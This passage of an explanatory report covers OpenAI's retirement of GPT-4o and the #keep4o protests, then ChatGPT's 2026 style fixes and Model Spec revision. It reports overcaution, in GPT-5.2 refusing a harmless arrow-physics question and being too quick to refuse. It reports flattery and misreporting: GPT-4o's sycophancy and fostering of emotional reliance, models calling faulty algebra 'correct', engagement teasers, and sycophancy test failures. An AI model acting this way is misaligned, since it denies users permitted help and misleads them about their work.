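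OpenAI's other main reason was low use. Most people had moved to GPT-5.2, and "only 0.1% of users" still chose GPT-4o each day. Retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* added that every extra model needs customer support, testing and safety monitoring, and takes up computing capacity and space in the menu.

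OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice. Altman had promised "plenty of notice" in August, as TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026) noted, but he had not said how much. Two weeks is enough time to try a new preset, but it is short for someone who has built a business or a daily routine around one model.

According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, customers on its Business, Enterprise and Edu plans could keep using GPT-4o inside custom GPTs until April 3, seven weeks after individual subscribers lost it. People kept their old conversations, but newer models would write any further replies.

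GPT-4o also remained available to software developers through OpenAI's API, so determined users could still reach it with other software. But as Wu describes, on February 17 OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest, the API model that had followed the version in ChatGPT. The newest fixed version left was from November 2024, before any of the 2025 updates. In March 2025 OpenAI had said it planned to bring that month's improvements to a fixed version, but as of August 2026 it had not released one. People who moved to the API could therefore keep using GPT-4o, but probably not quite the same version they had used in ChatGPT.

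By Wu's count, GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for 641 days, 451 of them as the default. Only the original ChatGPT model had been the default for as long.

### Safety concerns and lawsuits

The January notice did not mention safety as a reason for retiring GPT-4o. According to ChatAI's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift*, OpenAI also had not directly linked the decision to concerns about flattery.

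OpenAI did have concerns about GPT-4o. It had withdrawn one version for sycophancy, and its tests still found the model more sycophantic than GPT-5. In August 2025 OpenAI also wrote that GPT-5 had reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. Wu quotes a blunter post from a member of OpenAI's technical staff who goes by roon on X, and who wrote on November 6 that GPT-4o was "an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon". An aligned model behaves as its developers intend and doesn't work against its users' interests. Roon later deleted the post.

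OpenAI also faced lawsuits. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide alleged that GPT-4o had contributed to his death. OpenAI denied responsibility. In November, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discussed both "additional suicide lawsuits" and the fate of GPT-4o. The plaintiffs' allegations alone don't establish that GPT-4o caused a death or that another model would have prevented it. The lawsuits may have given OpenAI a reason to retire the model, though it did not mention that reason in January.

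Roon's remark made relations with the protesters worse, as did an earlier joke at the launch of GPT-5, when OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. The demonstration was harmless if GPT-4o was just software, but some viewers thought of it as a friend.

### The first nine days of Keep4o

Lai (2026) studied the start of the campaign in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, a paper that appeared at CHI, a conference on how people use computers. It covers 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o, which 381 accounts wrote from August 6 to 14, 2025. The ten most active accounts wrote 28% of the posts, and one account wrote 79. About 40% of the posts were replies, most often to Altman.

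Two researchers read every post and checked it for ten themes. About 13% of posts expressed dependence on GPT-4o as a tool, about 27% expressed emotional attachment to it, and 6.3% expressed both. If the two had been unrelated, only about 3.5% of posts would have expressed both. Almost half of the posts about dependence also expressed attachment, so the protesters can't be neatly divided into workers and lonely people. One wrote that GPT-4o was "my partner in my creative business", which could describe either a tool or a colleague.

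The 13% figure also overstates how many posts were about work. Most of it comes from the theme "personal relevance", which covers users who felt valued, confident or understood. Only 3.7% of posts were about productivity or automation. The 27% figure for attachment may be too low, because it can't fully include the most common theme, treating the model as more than a tool, which appeared in 33% of posts.

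Many people described GPT-4o as an individual. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another regretted not getting to say goodbye. Others objected to GPT-5's manner more than to the loss of a friend. One wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter," and added that plenty of smart people are unpleasant.

Lai also searched the posts by computer for complaints about losing the choice of model, appeals to users' rights, and expressions of grief or attachment. The table compares posts that mentioned lost choice with those that didn't. The risk ratio is the first percentage divided by the second, so a ratio of 2 means the language was twice as common in posts that mentioned lost choice.

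| Mention of lost choice | Kind of protest | Posts with the mention | Other posts | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Rights | 27.7% | 14.9% | 1.85 (1.28–2.68) |
| Any | Grief | 19.3% | 13.4% | 1.44 (0.91–2.28) |
| Explicit | Rights | 30.6% | 14.9% | 2.05 (1.42–2.97) |
| Explicit | Grief | 15.3% | 13.6% | 1.12 (0.64–1.96) |

People who complained about lost choice were more likely to appeal to rights, but not clearly more likely to express grief. Lai concluded that taking away the choice had turned private complaints into a collective protest. That fits one subscriber's comment, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

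The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Only 72 posts mentioned lost choice explicitly. Of the 31 with the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed", 51.6% also appealed to rights, compared with 14.6% of the other 41, which is about the same as everywhere else. The result for explicit mentions therefore depends on about 16 posts. The intervals for rights and grief also overlap, so mentions of lost choice might be linked to both.

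Someone who writes that OpenAI "forced" a change on them is also close to making an argument about consent. Lai used separate word lists for the two ideas, so no word counted twice, but the ideas are closely related. The searches also missed most of the posts that human readers had marked as about lost choice. The results show that the two complaints often appeared together, but can't establish that one led to the other.

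### Eight months of the campaign

Wu, an independent researcher, followed the campaign for much longer and published the results in August 2026. The study covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages by 6,270 accounts from August 1, 2025 to March 31, 2026, excluding replies and reposts. Posting rose sharply when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o, rose again around later changes, and peaked when OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

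GPT-4o mini classified the posts using Wu's written definitions. It marked 57,419 of them as clear enough to analyze and gave each a main theme where possible. The most common themes were OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company (15.3%), experiences with GPT-4o (14.9%), organizing the campaign (10.9%), user rights and AI governance (9.7%), and the model's distinctive value (9.5%). Another 7.9% were mainly about changes to the model's behavior or settings, including rerouting. Only 2.3% were mainly about switching to an alternative, and 22.8% had no clear main theme.

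About 40% of the posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes. The table shows how common each reason was among those posts. Each post could count toward at most two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and an ongoing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of its answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
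| Public benefit and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11.4% |

Posts often gave more than one of these reasons. Of the posts that praised GPT-4o's style or answers, 42% also mentioned trust or a relationship, and only 11% gave no other reason. By comparison, 34% of the posts that mentioned rights gave no other reason, so some people objected to how OpenAI made the decision without saying what GPT-4o meant to them.

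Nearly half of the posts made a demand, and many made more than one.

| Demand | Share of posts that made a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain and answer for its decisions | 46.3% |
| Restore or keep GPT-4o | 42.1% |
| Stop or reverse changes to its behavior, including rerouting | 20.8% |
| Give users more control over models | 19.8% |
| Stop stigmatizing GPT-4o's users | 12.9% |
| Respect the rights and welfare of people or AI | 12.2% |
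| Make transitions fairer | 11.6% |
| Preserve old models or allow independent use | 3.5% |
| Compensate users for losses | 1.1% |

More than half of the posts that asked for GPT-4o back also asked for something else. Restoring the model would have met the demand in the second row but not resolved the complaints about rerouting. OpenAI could have explained its decisions better without restoring it. Of the posts that asked for fairer transitions, 48% said there was no equivalent replacement and 44% appealed to rights.

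These percentages are approximate. By the time of publication, Wu had checked the coding of reasons on a sample of 200 posts, but had not yet tested the coding of themes and demands. For the six main reasons, agreement between a human coder and the majority of five AI models was moderate to good, ranging from 0.52 to 0.80 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A difference between 46% and 42% could easily come from how the model applied the definitions.

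### What the two samples can show

Lai's sample is better for understanding the first shock, because people read every post and it includes replies. Wu's is better for following the campaign through the rerouting dispute and the final removal, and it includes people who don't write in English. The change from grief in Lai's paper to accountability in Wu's might reflect a real shift, since by February protesters had six more months of OpenAI's decisions to complain about. But the researchers also defined their categories differently. Lai's coders looked for attachment anywhere in a post, while Wu counted it as a reason only if the writer used it to argue for keeping the model.

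Neither sample represents ChatGPT's users, or even the people who used GPT-4o. People who were happy with GPT-5, or who missed GPT-4o but disliked campaigns, had little reason to post under #keep4o. Those who did post were writing for an audience, so they may have exaggerated their grief or hidden it behind an argument about rights. The studies show which arguments the campaigners made, but finding out how many other people agreed would require a survey of ordinary users.

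### Grief on Reddit after chatbots changed

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues studied how people's posts changed after an update (Boles, 2026, *Chatbot attachment issues*, Harvard Gazette). They analyzed 54,861 posts from the Reddit forums for ChatGPT and Replika, an AI companion app, comparing the 30 days before a major change with the 30 days after it.

The change for ChatGPT users was the launch of GPT-5. Replika users had suddenly lost erotic role-play in February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. Adults outside Italy lost it too, and some took the update as a romantic rejection.

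| Forum | Negative posts before | Negative posts after | Posts about loss that also mentioned mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 13% | 38% | About 20% |
| ChatGPT | 20% | 33% | About 15% |

Sadness and anger about loss also increased on both forums, where users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The reaction was stronger for Replika, which is meant for close relationships, but still considerable for ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general assistant.

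The before-and-after comparison is useful because complaints about ChatGPT were common before GPT-5 too. But it can't isolate the effect of a colder personality, because GPT-5 also arrived with a broken router and new usage limits, and some of the extra negative posts were probably about those. The last column counts only posts that expressed loss, and the researchers detected mental health mentions from words such as "depressed", which people use loosely. De Freitas also warned that Reddit users are not typical, and he expected ordinary users to react less strongly.

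An earlier study of such attachments, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), found that active Replika users felt closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn its loss more than that of any other technology. These users regularly used a companion app, so the findings can't be applied to everyone who chats with ChatGPT.

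### How 0.1% of users can have a large stake

OpenAI put GPT-4o's remaining users at 0.1%. ChatAI applied that figure to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and got about 800,000 people. The true number could be lower if OpenAI meant 0.1% of ChatGPT's daily users. It could also be higher, because a daily count would miss most people who used GPT-4o only once a week.

Free users couldn't choose GPT-4o, so the share using it was higher among people who could. For example, if 5% of users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users. Rerouting may also have driven some people away from GPT-4o before OpenAI measured how many still used it.

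The size of a group also says nothing about how much each member loses. Suppose that removing GPT-4o makes ChatGPT slightly better for everyone else, by an amount *g* per person, and costs each GPT-4o user an amount *L*. With 999 other people for every GPT-4o user, the removal does more harm than good if

*L* > 999 × *g*

That bar may be lower than it looks, because *g* could be very small. If the benefit to each of the others were worth one cent a month, the removal would do net harm once GPT-4o's users each lost more than about $10 a month. They were paying at least $20 a month for ChatGPT, and some used GPT-4o for hours every day.

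The calculation can also support retiring GPT-4o. If the money and staff spent on it would otherwise have produced an improvement worth ten cents a month to each of the other users, the break-even point would rise to about $100. What people would pay to keep a model may also differ from how much it benefits them. Someone who depends on a flattering chatbot might value it highly but be better off without it, and *L* would then be negative.

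In an A/B test of 10,000 randomly chosen users, only about ten would choose GPT-4o each day, so the average would barely change even if all ten canceled their subscriptions.

### Continuity, choice and an unsafe model

The protesters' best argument is that OpenAI encouraged them to rely on GPT-4o and then treated it as interchangeable with its successors. Wu distinguishes between replacing a model technically and replacing it for its users. A new model can be better on average and still be worse for a novelist who has spent a year learning how the old one responds. The novelist also can't take GPT-4o to another company. Lai points out that people who can't take what they value with them tend to protest instead of leaving.

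Users can keep some continuity without the old model. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments, found that model updates could disrupt people's AI companions and that users tried to preserve them, for example by writing instructions for how they should behave. Users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down, also tried to recreate their companions on other services, according to a 2024 study by Jaime Banks that Lai cites. These methods help people who think of their companion as a personality they can describe, but not the person who sees Rui as GPT-4o itself.

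Companies could also make the ending easier. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found from discussions in AI companion communities that people's reactions depended partly on how final the loss seemed and how human they thought the chatbot was. It also found that no platform had deliberately designed an ending for such relationships. *[Paper] What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a summary on OpenAI's forum of a paper on the same subject, lists possible remedies, including advance notice, a gradual "sunset mode", chat histories that people can export and read, and a review of the psychological effects before a major update. The proposals are sensible, but the paper relied mainly on English Reddit posts, so it can't show that they would reduce anyone's distress.

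A right to use any old model forever is harder to defend, because OpenAI would have to maintain each one and check its safety for fewer and fewer people. Some protesters asked OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights, which would give them lasting access at little cost to the company. But nobody could then withdraw the model or add safeguards to every copy, a serious drawback if it harmed some users.

OpenAI's case for retiring GPT-4o was reasonable but incomplete. Low use and better customization are good reasons to retire a model, and people who mainly wanted a friendlier tone could now choose one. If safety was part of the decision, OpenAI should have said so. Users could then have argued about the evidence, and people who had relied on GPT-4o in a crisis would have known to be careful.

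The 15-day notice is also hard to explain. An urgent safety problem would justify notice that short, or shorter, but OpenAI kept offering GPT-4o to developers and, until April, to organizations. Those customers may have used it for less risky things than conversations about loneliness. If the retirement wasn't urgent, though, OpenAI could have let individual subscribers keep the model until April too.

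Attachment can also make it harder to withdraw a model that should be replaced. After the August backlash, GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for another six months, although OpenAI already had a less sycophantic replacement. Rerouting let OpenAI limit the risk in the meantime without removing the model, but it angered the people it was meant to protect. A company that expects this reaction might wait too long to withdraw a more dangerous model. If flattery increases attachment, users may also resist most strongly when a company withdraws the models that most need replacing.

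That is a reason to avoid creating unhealthy dependence and to tell users early that any model is temporary. It doesn't show that the protesters were unwell. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient, but he thinks it also means a company's decisions can hurt them. Sara Megan Kay, who has had a Replika companion since 2021, made a similar point about people who choose AI for companionship, telling Axios, "We're lonely, not stupid" (*AI companions are filling the human connection gaps*, 2026). In Wu's study, about one in eight of the posts with demands objected to stigma, such as portraying GPT-4o's users as addicted or delusional.

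### Later retirements

OpenAI continued to remove models, usually with more notice than it had given for GPT-4o. On March 11, 2026, it removed GPT-5.1, which it had promoted as warmer, from ChatGPT after four months. On May 28, it announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 in 30 days and o3, a reasoning model, in 90. Under *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, it has also let those customers turn on some older models for a limited transition period.

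GPT-5.5 was next. A Russian news report, *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию. Модель исчезнет из ChatGPT 14 октября* (Jin, 2026), gave its removal date about four weeks in advance. The table shows the notice periods, which are minimums for the last two models because they are counted from the first of these news reports.

| Model | Removal from ChatGPT | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | February 13, 2026 | 15 days |
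| GPT-4.5 | June 27, 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | August 26, 2026 | 90 days |
| GPT-5.5 | October 14, 2026 | At least 27 days |
| GPT-5.6 | December 23, 2026 (planned) | At least 29 days |

Some objections to the removal of GPT-5.5, which had lasted less than six months, were practical. *永别了，GPT-5.5* ("Farewell, GPT-5.5", 2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, compared the removal to a forced relocation. It argued that newer models use more computation to reason about each request, so making people move from a small, efficient model raises their costs.

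OpenAI had suggested GPT-5.6 Sol as one of two replacements for GPT-5.5. By late November it had set a date for removing GPT-5.6 too, so anyone who switched to it on October 14 would have it for ten weeks. The Spanish report *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (Qué!, 2026) described users protesting on X about losing their favorite model. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported that fans considered its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior, and quoted users saying "this is painful".

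## 2026: cutting mannerisms and overcorrecting

While some users were protesting the loss of GPT-4o, others were complaining about its successors' habits. ChatGPT told people to take a breath, ended answers with teasers or began them with the user's name. OpenAI tried to reduce these habits one at a time between February and December 2026. Some remained in a milder form. OpenAI overcorrected the use of names, and ChatGPT almost stopped using them.

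### Unwanted reassurance and warnings

In January, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. It said the February 10 update gave the model a more "measured and grounded" tone and made answers to how-to questions and requests for advice more reliably begin with the most important information. OpenAI didn't name the complaint behind the change, but its March 3 announcement of the next model, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), suggests one. The company admitted there that GPT-5.2 Instant could sound "cringe" because it was overbearing or made unwarranted assumptions about users' feelings and intentions. Users had also found it preachy and too quick to refuse. Some reportedly canceled their subscriptions over its tone, according to Data Phoenix's *GPT-5.3 Instant will hopefully stop telling users they are not broken*.

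OpenAI published pairs of answers from GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant. In one pair, a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco, and GPT-5.2 Instant's answer begins "you're not broken, and it's not just you". OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3 Instant left this out and went straight to the answer.

That is only partly true. OpenAI had removed the most irritating sentence, but GPT-5.3's answer still comforts a user who hadn't asked for comfort. According to its first sentence, the reason is "not usually because there's something wrong with them", and further down are the lines "You might not be the problem" and "Not a personal failure". The new answer also has nine numbered sections, three more than the old one.

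Another pair shows a clearer improvement. A user wants help calculating an arrow's path over a very long distance. GPT-5.2 explains at length that it can't help anyone hit a real target, then offers to help with a story, a simulation or a physics lesson. GPT-5.3 asks for the arrow's speed and the distance, and works through an example in which an arrow leaving the bow at 91 meters per second would travel about 845 meters without air resistance, though 200 to 350 meters is more realistic. The old model's caveats came from a judgment about safety, so this update changed what ChatGPT would help with as well as how it sounded.

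OpenAI gave no figures for how often either model reassured people or added caveats. It measured hallucinations, or invented facts. On questions about subjects such as medicine, law and finance, the new model's hallucination rate was 26.8% lower with web search and 19.7% lower without it. OpenAI said that problems of tone "don't always show up in benchmarks" and acknowledged that ChatGPT could still sound stilted or too literal in languages such as Japanese and Korean.

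Eric Hal Schwartz tried five prompts on both models for TechRadar's *These 5 prompts really showed how ChatGPT 5.3 still has plenty of ‘cringe’*. The table shows three of the five.

| Prompt | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| "I just burned my toast" | "One burnt slice of toast does not define your life or your abilities" | "Burning toast happens to everyone" |
| What to do about forgotten grocery bags | "You’re not a terrible person" | Says it is easy to feel "a little guilty" |
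| Why a dishwasher smells | Opens with a paragraph on dishwasher odors | Lists causes at once, with soothing asides |

Schwartz found GPT-5.3 more concise and less heavy-handed, but still too eager to comfort people. He used five prompts chosen to provoke this behavior, so his results can't show how common it was. They are consistent with OpenAI's own example about dating.

### Teasers, emojis and bullet points

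OpenAI wrote on March 3 that it was trying to keep ChatGPT's personality consistent from one update to the next. On March 16 it changed GPT-5.3 Instant again, to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "If you want…" and "You’ll never believe…".

One of the sample answers in the March 3 announcement ended with a teaser. After explaining the biggest signing of the baseball offseason, GPT-5.3 offered to explain why the offseason had "felt quieter than expected despite huge implications". A teaser withholds information so that the user will ask for it, unlike an offer to draft an email, which makes clear what the user will get. If the withheld information matters, the model could have included it in the answer.

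OpenAI didn't explain why ChatGPT ended answers with teasers. The habit may have come from reward signals or A/B tests that favored answers people replied to, or from the example answers used in fine-tuning, but these are guesses. Testers had also found the April 2025 version of GPT-4o too eager to keep conversations going.

The next default model arrived on May 5. In *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), OpenAI promised fewer unnecessary follow-up questions, less "overformatting" and fewer "gratuitous emojis", while keeping the model's warmth. People had been complaining about emojis since the January 2025 update, and the samples from March show why the complaints continued. GPT-5.3's account of the baseball signing had emojis in its headings and four checkmarks near the end. Its poem about a mailman's last day, which OpenAI had chosen to show how much better the model wrote, ended with a mailbox emoji.

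GPT-5.5 Instant used about 30.2% fewer words and 29.2% fewer lines, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.5 Instant as ChatGPT’s New Default Model*. Tom's Guide's *I tested GPT-5.5 Instant* noted that OpenAI's figure of roughly 30% applied to "certain scenarios", and its reviewer also found the answers shorter.

Going by these two percentages, the answers had become shorter, but their lines were about the same length on average. An old answer with 100 words in 10 lines would now have about 70 words in 7 lines, which is still about 10 words per line. That may be why OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant again on May 28, this time to produce fewer "overly long or bullet-heavy responses".

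In another pair of samples, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 both approve a user's work before checking it, a habit that OpenAI didn't mention. The user uploads some algebra that contains a mistake and asks, "look okay?" GPT-5.3 begins by calling it "clean and correct", and GPT-5.5 begins, "Yes - this is correct." Both then test the user's answer and find that it fails. GPT-5.3 wrongly decides that the equation has no solution, while GPT-5.5 finds the faulty step and solves the equation correctly.

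OpenAI presented this as progress in accuracy, which it was, and also reported 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 on high-stakes questions. But a student who read only the first line would have been misled by either model. The opening may have been a bad guess rather than an attempt to please, since the model wrote it before checking, but the effect on the student is the same as that of flattery.

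### GPT-6: more visual, and perhaps still flattering

After months of removing clutter from ChatGPT's answers, OpenAI let it include graphics, buttons, forms and charts, a change Wheatley (2026) described in *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive*. In one demonstration, ChatGPT answered a question about assembling a seven-speed bicycle by showing pictures of the main parts, each with a button for learning more. In another, it planned a lamb roast and gave a recipe that recalculated the ingredients when the user changed the number of guests.

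Aarush Selvan, a product manager at OpenAI, said that for everyday tasks "the most helpful answers aren’t just text". An interactive recipe that adjusts itself is useful in a way that a row of checkmarks is not. Simple questions still get plain text, and users can ask for an interactive version. But the model selects when to use interactive features, so it could overuse them as earlier models overused bold text.

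TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, published on September 12, found Reddit users divided over whether ChatGPT still flattered them. Some felt that recent versions were less relentlessly agreeable than GPT-4o. The writer, Becca Caddy, wondered whether sycophancy had declined or had only become harder to spot. The article appeared more than three weeks before GPT-6 reached ordinary chats, so the comments were probably about earlier models.

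In the FIGS experiments, GPT-6 Astra still failed the sycophancy check about a quarter of the time with an ordinary system prompt. The chatbots in those tests rarely failed in their first reply, so both sides on Reddit could be right. Someone who asks a single question may see little flattery, while someone who argues for ten messages may find that the model gives in. The rate inside ChatGPT could differ because the researchers used a simulated user and their own prompts.

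Reactions to GPT-6.2 in late November were mixed with regret over the planned removal of GPT-5.6, whose fans thought the new model was worse. The most specific complaint about GPT-6.2's manner was about names.

### Too many names, then hardly any

ChatGPT can know a user's name from its memory or from the conversation. A user named Maria may find it kind if ChatGPT says "Good luck tomorrow, Maria" before a job interview, but if it starts an answer about printer settings with her name, and then does the same in the next ten answers, it begins to sound like a sales technique.

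In September 2026, Reddit users complained that ChatGPT was opening nearly every response with their names, Keverenge reported. OpenAI told the model to use names less often.

After GPT-6.2 came out, users began complaining of the opposite problem, that ChatGPT didn't use their names. One user on X went six conversations without seeing theirs, though ChatGPT knew it. Others described the same thing on Reddit. In one case, ChatGPT remembered a user's preferred nickname but called them generic pet names instead.

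Justin Bleuel of OpenAI thanked the user on X for reporting the problem and said a fix was coming. He said the company had asked "the previous model" to use names less often and had "overcorrected". The fix was still reaching users on December 8.

Some users had asked ChatGPT to explain, and it told them it had instructions to avoid using their names unless they explicitly asked it to. OpenAI has confirmed that it wanted ChatGPT to use names less, but not that it gave this stricter instruction. Chatbots sometimes repeat their system prompts accurately, but they also invent plausible reasons for something a user has just pointed out, so ChatGPT's account is weak evidence of what its instructions were.

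### Why "less often" can become "almost never"

OpenAI hasn't explained how the overcorrection happened, or whether it changed the system prompt, the training or both. The explanations below are conjecture.

Suppose OpenAI changed the system prompt to tell the model to use the user's name less often. "Less often" describes a rate across many replies, but the model writes one reply at a time and usually can't tell how often it has used the name elsewhere. A person given the same instruction would remember saying "Maria" yesterday and feel free to say it again next week. For the model, the safest way to comply in any single reply is to leave the name out, and if it does that every time, it never uses the name at all.

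The same instruction can also affect two models very differently. A simple way to show this is with log-odds, a scale on which 50% is zero, higher chances are positive and lower ones are negative. Suppose *p* is the chance that a reply contains the user's name, and the instruction lowers the log-odds by a fixed amount *k*:

ln( *p*after / (1 − *p*after) ) = ln( *p*before / (1 − *p*before) ) − *k*

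The numbers in this table are invented.

| Model | Names before the instruction | *k* | Names after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 90% of replies | 3.6 | 20% |
| Newer model that uses names less anyway | 30% | 3.6 | 1.2% |
| Newer model that follows instructions more strictly | 90% | 7.2 | 0.7% |

An instruction that works well on the older model nearly eliminates names in both newer ones. OpenAI may have written it for a model that overused names and then kept it for GPT-6.2, which would fit Bleuel's reference to "the previous model." The user on X would have noticed the difference. If six conversations contained 30 replies in total, and each reply had an independent 20% chance of including the name, the chance of never seeing it would be about 1 in 800. At 0.7% per reply, it would be about 80%.

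Training could have the same result, because repeated training can amplify a small dislike just as it amplified small preferences for bold text and goblins. Suppose a grader takes 0.05 off the score of any reply with an unnecessary name. Between two otherwise equal replies, the one without the name scores higher, so training makes names rarer. The penalty stays the same however rare names become, so further training keeps reducing them. If the grader also mistakes some welcome uses for unnecessary ones, those disappear too.

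A test written in response to the September complaints might also have missed the problem. If it checked only whether the model used names too often, a model that never used them would get a perfect score. OpenAI would have needed to set a minimum as well as a maximum, or include examples of replies where a name was welcome. Users are also slower to notice missing names, since a name at the start of every answer is irritating within minutes, but it may take several conversations to realize that the model has stopped using it.

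Asking a model to do less of something can have too little effect as well as too much. Users who told ChatGPT in early 2025 to stop using emojis often saw them return after a few replies, and OpenAI was still trying to reduce emoji use more than a year after its first attempt. How strongly a model will respond is hard to predict, so OpenAI has to measure the result each time it changes the instruction or the model.

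Telling the model when to use a name might work better. It can apply an instruction such as "Use it in a greeting or a personal moment, and don't open routine answers with it" using only the current conversation. Some people would still want their name used more often, and others never. A saved preference could serve both if the model followed it.

### The October revision of the Model Spec

On October 29, about a month before GPT-6.2 came out, OpenAI retired most of the detailed style guidance in its Model Spec. The early 2025 version had a section called "Use appropriate style", which OpenAI described as default guidance on formatting and delivery, from bullet points to voice conversations. Style is now supposed to adapt to people's preferences, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

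OpenAI wants its models to use good judgment "in situations their instructions don’t explicitly address". To help with this, it added a subsection to its Model Spec, "consider context carefully", on how models should use earlier conversations, memories and other evidence to infer what someone wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, summarized the guidance as using this evidence without overgeneralizing from it or letting it override the details of a request.

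For names, this would mean having no general rule about how often to use them. ChatGPT might use Maria's name now and then if she chats with it and signs her messages, and leave names out for someone who types only commands. It would also have to notice when Maria's request was urgent and she just wanted the answer.

A model that adapts to people's preferences could easily start telling them what they want to hear. The Spec is meant to prevent this by making objectivity a stronger default than style. For example, ChatGPT may infer that a novelist enjoys a chatty tone, but not that she wants flattery about her first chapter.

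Mowshowitz also quotes a passage from the new text that criticizes both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides" what a person really wants. The passage gives the example of an angry email that the user may later regret sending. The model can point this out and help the user think it over, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision. A thumbs-up given before the email is sent would be weak evidence of which reply was more helpful.

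Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had removed the whole "love humanity" and "be curious" sections, along with references to kindness. He argued that OpenAI was wrong to call this deleting style guidance, because loving humanity isn't a matter of style. The Spec's five new values do include "care", which covers attending to the circumstances of the people affected. But care in that sense is mostly about doing a job responsibly, and a model can do that without being kind or curious.

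His other main criticism, which may matter more for ChatGPT's manner, was that many of the new examples had obvious answers and so failed to teach a model what to do in hard cases. If OpenAI replaces rules with judgment, the examples have to convey much of what the rules used to spell out. A hard case in style might be a grieving user who asks a practical question about a funeral, since some people would want comfort first and others only the information.

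Judgment is also harder to check than a rule. Anyone can count emojis, but only the user can say whether ChatGPT used the right number for them. With fewer published rules about style, users have less to cite when they think a new default is a mistake.

Under the revision, OpenAI can still put narrow instructions about style in a system prompt or build them into training, and one about names evidently shaped GPT-6.2. Bleuel didn't say when OpenAI first gave that instruction, so it may predate the new Spec. Mowshowitz considered the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and OpenAI conceded that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it. The company was trying new training methods to teach the five values, but had not yet published results showing whether relying on judgment gives the models a better manner than rules did.
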